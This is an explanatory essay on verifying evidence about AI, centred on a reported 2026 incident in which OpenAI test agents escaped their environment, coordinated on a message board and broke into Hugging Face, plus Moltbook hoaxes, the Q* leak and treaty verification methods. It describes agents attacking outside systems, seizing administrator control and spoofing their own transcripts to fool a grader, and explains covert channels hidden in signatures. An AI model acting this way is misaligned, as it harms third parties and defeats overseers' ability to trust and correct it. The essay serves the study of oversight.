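| Intelligence about a rival's project | An intelligence service | Outsiders usually can't tell | Satellite images of data centres, chip sales, electricity use |

Transcripts are the hardest of these to authenticate. Someone forging a minister's letter has to imitate the minister, but a company can forge an AI model's transcript by asking the same model to write another one. The same model then wrote both the real and the false transcripts, so no detector could reliably tell them apart by style.

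Authentic test results can also mislead. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. When the public version came out in April 2025, Epoch AI, the organisation that built the test, measured about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, probably with more computing power.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

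In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July. The company had a log of more than 17,000 actions and could tell that AI agents were responsible, but did not know whose they were.

OpenAI discovered the connection four days later. According to OpenAI, its staff were investigating an internal security alert when they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the attack on 21 July.

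The match was strong evidence because each company had gathered its records before it knew about the other's. An unrelated intruder might have found the same credentials, but would have had little reason to leave behind the name of an OpenAI server. The admission was also against OpenAI's interest, as Zimmermann's was against Germany's.

Hugging Face published a fuller timeline at the end of July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs on an outside computer that the agents had taken over, then compared them with its own platform's logs. This comparison was important because the agents could have edited the logs on the computer they controlled.

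Neither set of logs came from OpenAI, so even someone who distrusts OpenAI completely can use them to establish what the agents did to Hugging Face and when. But the logs don't show how the agents reasoned or what OpenAI's staff knew, and OpenAI holds nearly all the records that would show this.

### What METR received

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine some of those records. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about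 700 of them joined the attack.

The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it gave them 1,196 transcripts selected more broadly, including some they already had. OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no evidence to the contrary.

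METR also tested whether the transcripts were complete. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched for the transcript in which each was written. It concluded that the agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the messages. If OpenAI had left out the agents behind a tenth of the messages, the sample would probably have included about ten that METR could not trace.

This test is good at detecting accidental gaps. It would be less likely to catch a company that had deleted an agent's messages along with its transcript, because OpenAI supplied both sets of records. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but METR could not have ruled it out from the records alone.

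The agents were a more likely source of false records. They wrongly believed that an automated grader would check their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, more than 7% of the total. All the entries were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST".

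A more skilful falsification might have gone unnoticed, but METR replies that it would then have expected to find some attempts of intermediate quality, and it found none. This argument is reasonable but weaker for the message board, because the agents had gained administrator control of the system that held the board by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed anything important in between but can't rule it out. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the researchers never saw agents successfully edit the authoritative copies of their transcripts.

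Many transcripts ran to millions of word fragments, far too much text for three people to read. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered roughly 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. METR says it can't rule out that the model deliberately misled it. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have helped, since that model would probably have made different mistakes.

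OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. The agreed period ended on 13 July, so the investigation did not cover the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. The researchers could not run the unreleased model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own staff could not either. The investigation's scope did not include assessing OpenAI's safeguards or checking OpenAI's report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the researchers' report, although METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, this removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

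### Authentic records, disputed meaning

Nobody seems to have claimed that the logs or transcripts were fabricated. The disagreements have been about what they mean and what OpenAI left out.

Hugging Face believed the agents had attacked it to steal the answers to their test. METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could fool it. The agents already had a way to produce answers but saw a risk that the grader would reject them. The actions in Hugging Face's logs fit both explanations. METR's is probably better because METR had the agents' written reasoning, although what a model writes does not always reflect what drives its behaviour.

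The complaints about omissions are more serious. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left the exact instructions it gave the agents out of its report. California sued the company in November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faced it, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

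If California's figures are right, someone who authenticated every incident OpenAI published would still have missed about two thirds of the total. Legal demands can help because a company has less control over their scope than over what it shows a guest. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal order to provide evidence, in August. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding more information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

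### The Q* letter

Even the authorship of some other alarming texts about AI is uncertain. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and within five days agreed to take him back. Reuters then reported that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Two unnamed people had described the letter to Reuters, which had not seen it. Some people at OpenAI linked the discovery to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). A source told The Verge that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough.

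Soon afterwards, an unsigned text supposedly leaked from OpenAI appeared on the anonymous forum 4chan. It described an AI system that had broken AES-192, a widely used encryption method, and mentioned a project called Tundra. The NSA did have a Tundra project, which studied a technique for attacking such methods, but *Der Spiegel* had published a document about it in 2014. A forger could easily have known about the project, so this correct detail is weak evidence that the text was authentic.

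An authentic leak could have included a decrypted message that a sceptic had encrypted with AES-192. Anyone who could break the cipher could produce this, and it would have been much easier to check, since the sceptic would know within seconds that the answer was right. The 4chan text included no such evidence, but that does not prove forgery, because a real employee might not have been able to provide it. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 don't support the text, because newer models found them three years later.

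The project turned out to be real. About a week after the Reuters report, Altman called the news about it an "unfortunate leak". In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed Q* as Strawberry. In September, OpenAI released o1, the reasoning model that came out of this work. The project's existence was settled within days, and its general nature within ten months. But nobody has published the letter Reuters described or shown who wrote the 4chan text.

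An earlier answer would probably not have changed the board's decision. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review, which found that the board had dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not over product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI did not publish the full review, so outsiders must rely on the company's summary here too.

### People posing as AI on Moltbook

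Moltbook, an online forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. Within days, people were sharing screenshots that appeared to show agents proposing private channels that humans could not read. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared one of these posts on 30 January and described the forum as close to science fiction.

Doubts arose almost at once. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, checked three widely shared screenshots about private communication. He reported that two came from accounts linked to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and that the third showed a post that did not exist. On 2 February the security company Wiz reported that the forum had no way to check whether a poster was an AI. About 17,000 people owned its 1.5 million registered agents. Until Moltbook fixed its database,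 outsiders could also edit other accounts' posts, so even the forum's copy was unreliable evidence of what an agent had written.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to identify human influence on AI agents from the timing of their posts. The software behind many of the agents woke them at regular intervals, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while a person prompting it would disturb the pattern. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours give about 1.1.

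Li traced six viral phenomena. None began with a clearly autonomous agent, and three began with accounts whose posting times suggested human involvement. The method can misclassify accounts, because a person could schedule posts at regular times and an agent could post irregularly for technical reasons. It also can't detect whether an agent's owner had told it beforehand to write about escaping human control.

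It took less than a week to show that people could write the posts and had reportedly written some of the most famous ones. The authorship of many posts may never be settled. No important decision depended on knowing who wrote them, but the episode gave people a reason to dismiss similar material later.

Five months later, an agent in OpenAI's test wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". In a screenshot, this would have looked exactly like something from Moltbook, but it was much better evidence because METR could trace messages on the board to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, and Hugging Face had its own logs of what the agents then did.

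### Simmons's problem

States that agreed to limit AI would each want records from inside the other's data centres. Negotiators faced a similar problem in the late 1970s, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers on Soviet soil could detect underground explosions, but the Soviet Union would have a motive to change the data before it left the country. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, studied how both sides could trust the readings and described the work in *How to Insure That Data Acquired to Verify Treaty Compliance Are Trustworthy* (1988).

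If the sensor sent its readings unprotected, the host could replace the record of an explosion with one from a quiet day. Encrypting everything would prevent this, but the host could not then read the messages and might suspect that the sensor was being used to spy. A compromise was to send each reading unencrypted, with a check number computed from the reading and a secret key. The host could then read the data but could not compute the right check number for a false reading.

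However, the monitoring country would also have the key, so it could invent an explosion, attach a valid check number and accuse the host of cheating. A third country could not tell who was lying. Digital signatures solve this if the sensor creates its private key inside a sealed case and the key never leaves it, because neither country can then forge a reading.

Simmons found that a digital signature could carry a secret message. His example was a plan to move 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, with sensors whose signed readings would let the other side count the missiles without learning where they were. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In some signature methods, the signer chooses a random number each time, so the same reading has many valid signatures. A sensor rigged to reveal its location could try random numbers until the signature ended in the ten bits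 that identified its silo, which would take about a thousand attempts. The host would see only a valid signature. One remedy is a method that allows only one valid signature for each reading.

A host could also muffle the shock by setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity. The sensor would then sign authentic data that made the explosion look smaller than it was.

### Checking limits on AI computing

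Training a large AI model requires many specialised chips, so most proposals for verifying AI agreements try to monitor the chips. In November 2025 researchers at MIRI proposed a treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run at the limit would therefore take

10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds

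or about 29,000 chip-days. A state could do this in 100 days with about 290 chips, which would fit in an ordinary building. A limit of 10²⁶ would require 29,000 chips for the same period, and a site of that size would be much harder to hide.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to check compliance. One relies on security features in the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. These methods are largely independent, so a cheater would have to defeat several at once. But they warn that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested much of the technology.

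Inspectors could check the records of a declared training run by repeating parts of it. Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of this in 2023. The developer regularly saves copies of the model, and the inspector reruns a few randomly chosen stretches to see whether each leads to the next saved copy. If a fraction f of the stretches is false and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

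1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5% of the items are false and the inspector checks 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one false item is about 95%. In practice, different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the inspector has to allow small mismatches, and a cheat might hide changes within that allowance. Rerunning a declared project also gives no information about chips the state never declared.

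The location of a chip is easier to check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. A trusted computer can send a chip a question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer.

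This works only if the reply comes from that chip. The owner of a data centre can open the machines, just as a Soviet engineer could have dug up a seismometer. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys some secure processors use to sign reports of what they are running. Anyone with such a key can sign false reports, so an agreement would also need sealed cases and visits by inspectors to check the seals.

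Simmons's hidden messages would also be a bigger problem in AI. A missile's location fits in ten bits, but a device inside a data centre could gradually leak trade secrets or parts of a model. The host would therefore want to inspect everything the device sent, while the other side would want to be sure the host had not altered it. China would also have reason to distrust security features designed by an American company, just as many people distrusted the NSA's unexplained seeds.

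Companies could start with a simpler system. According to The Decoder, METR has urged them to record incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. If companies also published a hash of these records every night, as a ministry might for its letters, outsiders could detect later changes. But companies could still leave incidents out, so investigators would also need to talk to staff and outside victims.

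### False warnings, ignored warnings and deadlines

A government could restrict AI, or attack a rival's project, because of a forged warning. A fake transcript a few pages long would be much easier to make than the Niger uranium papers, and the rival could not easily disprove the transcript without revealing its real research. No major decision about AI is publicly known to have been based on such a forgery.

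People can also underestimate authentic evidence, as OpenAI's staff did. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test that were using an internal server as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the server, and they shut it down. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the message board was, and testing resumed on 7 July. Nobody had called the evidence fake, so a better test of authenticity would not have helped.

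The decision rule for military warnings also shows why stopping the test should have been easy. If an unchecked break-in is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary pause, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above 1/51, or about 2%. Bombing a rival's data centre requires much stronger evidence. If attacking because of a false report would be 20 times as bad as ignoring a true one, the chance that the report is true must be above 20/21, or about 95%, and no unsigned transcript could justify that much confidence.

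Deadlines for AI decisions are usually much longer than for a nuclear alert. Brzezinski thought the president might have seven minutes, whereas a secret training run of 100 days would leave enough time for inspectors to visit or for analysts to compare satellite images with electricity use. METR's investigation would also fit within such a run, since it took about four weeks from the agreement with OpenAI to publication.

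The time available depends on when someone notices. If a government learns of a banned run on day 90, it has ten days left and may not know it. Agents that are attacking other computers leave even less time. On 11 July, one agent found a way into Hugging Face in the early morning, hundreds of others joined in, and by the afternoon they were running their own programs on its servers. The company running such agents has a few hours, but it can switch them off first and then find out whether the warning was real.
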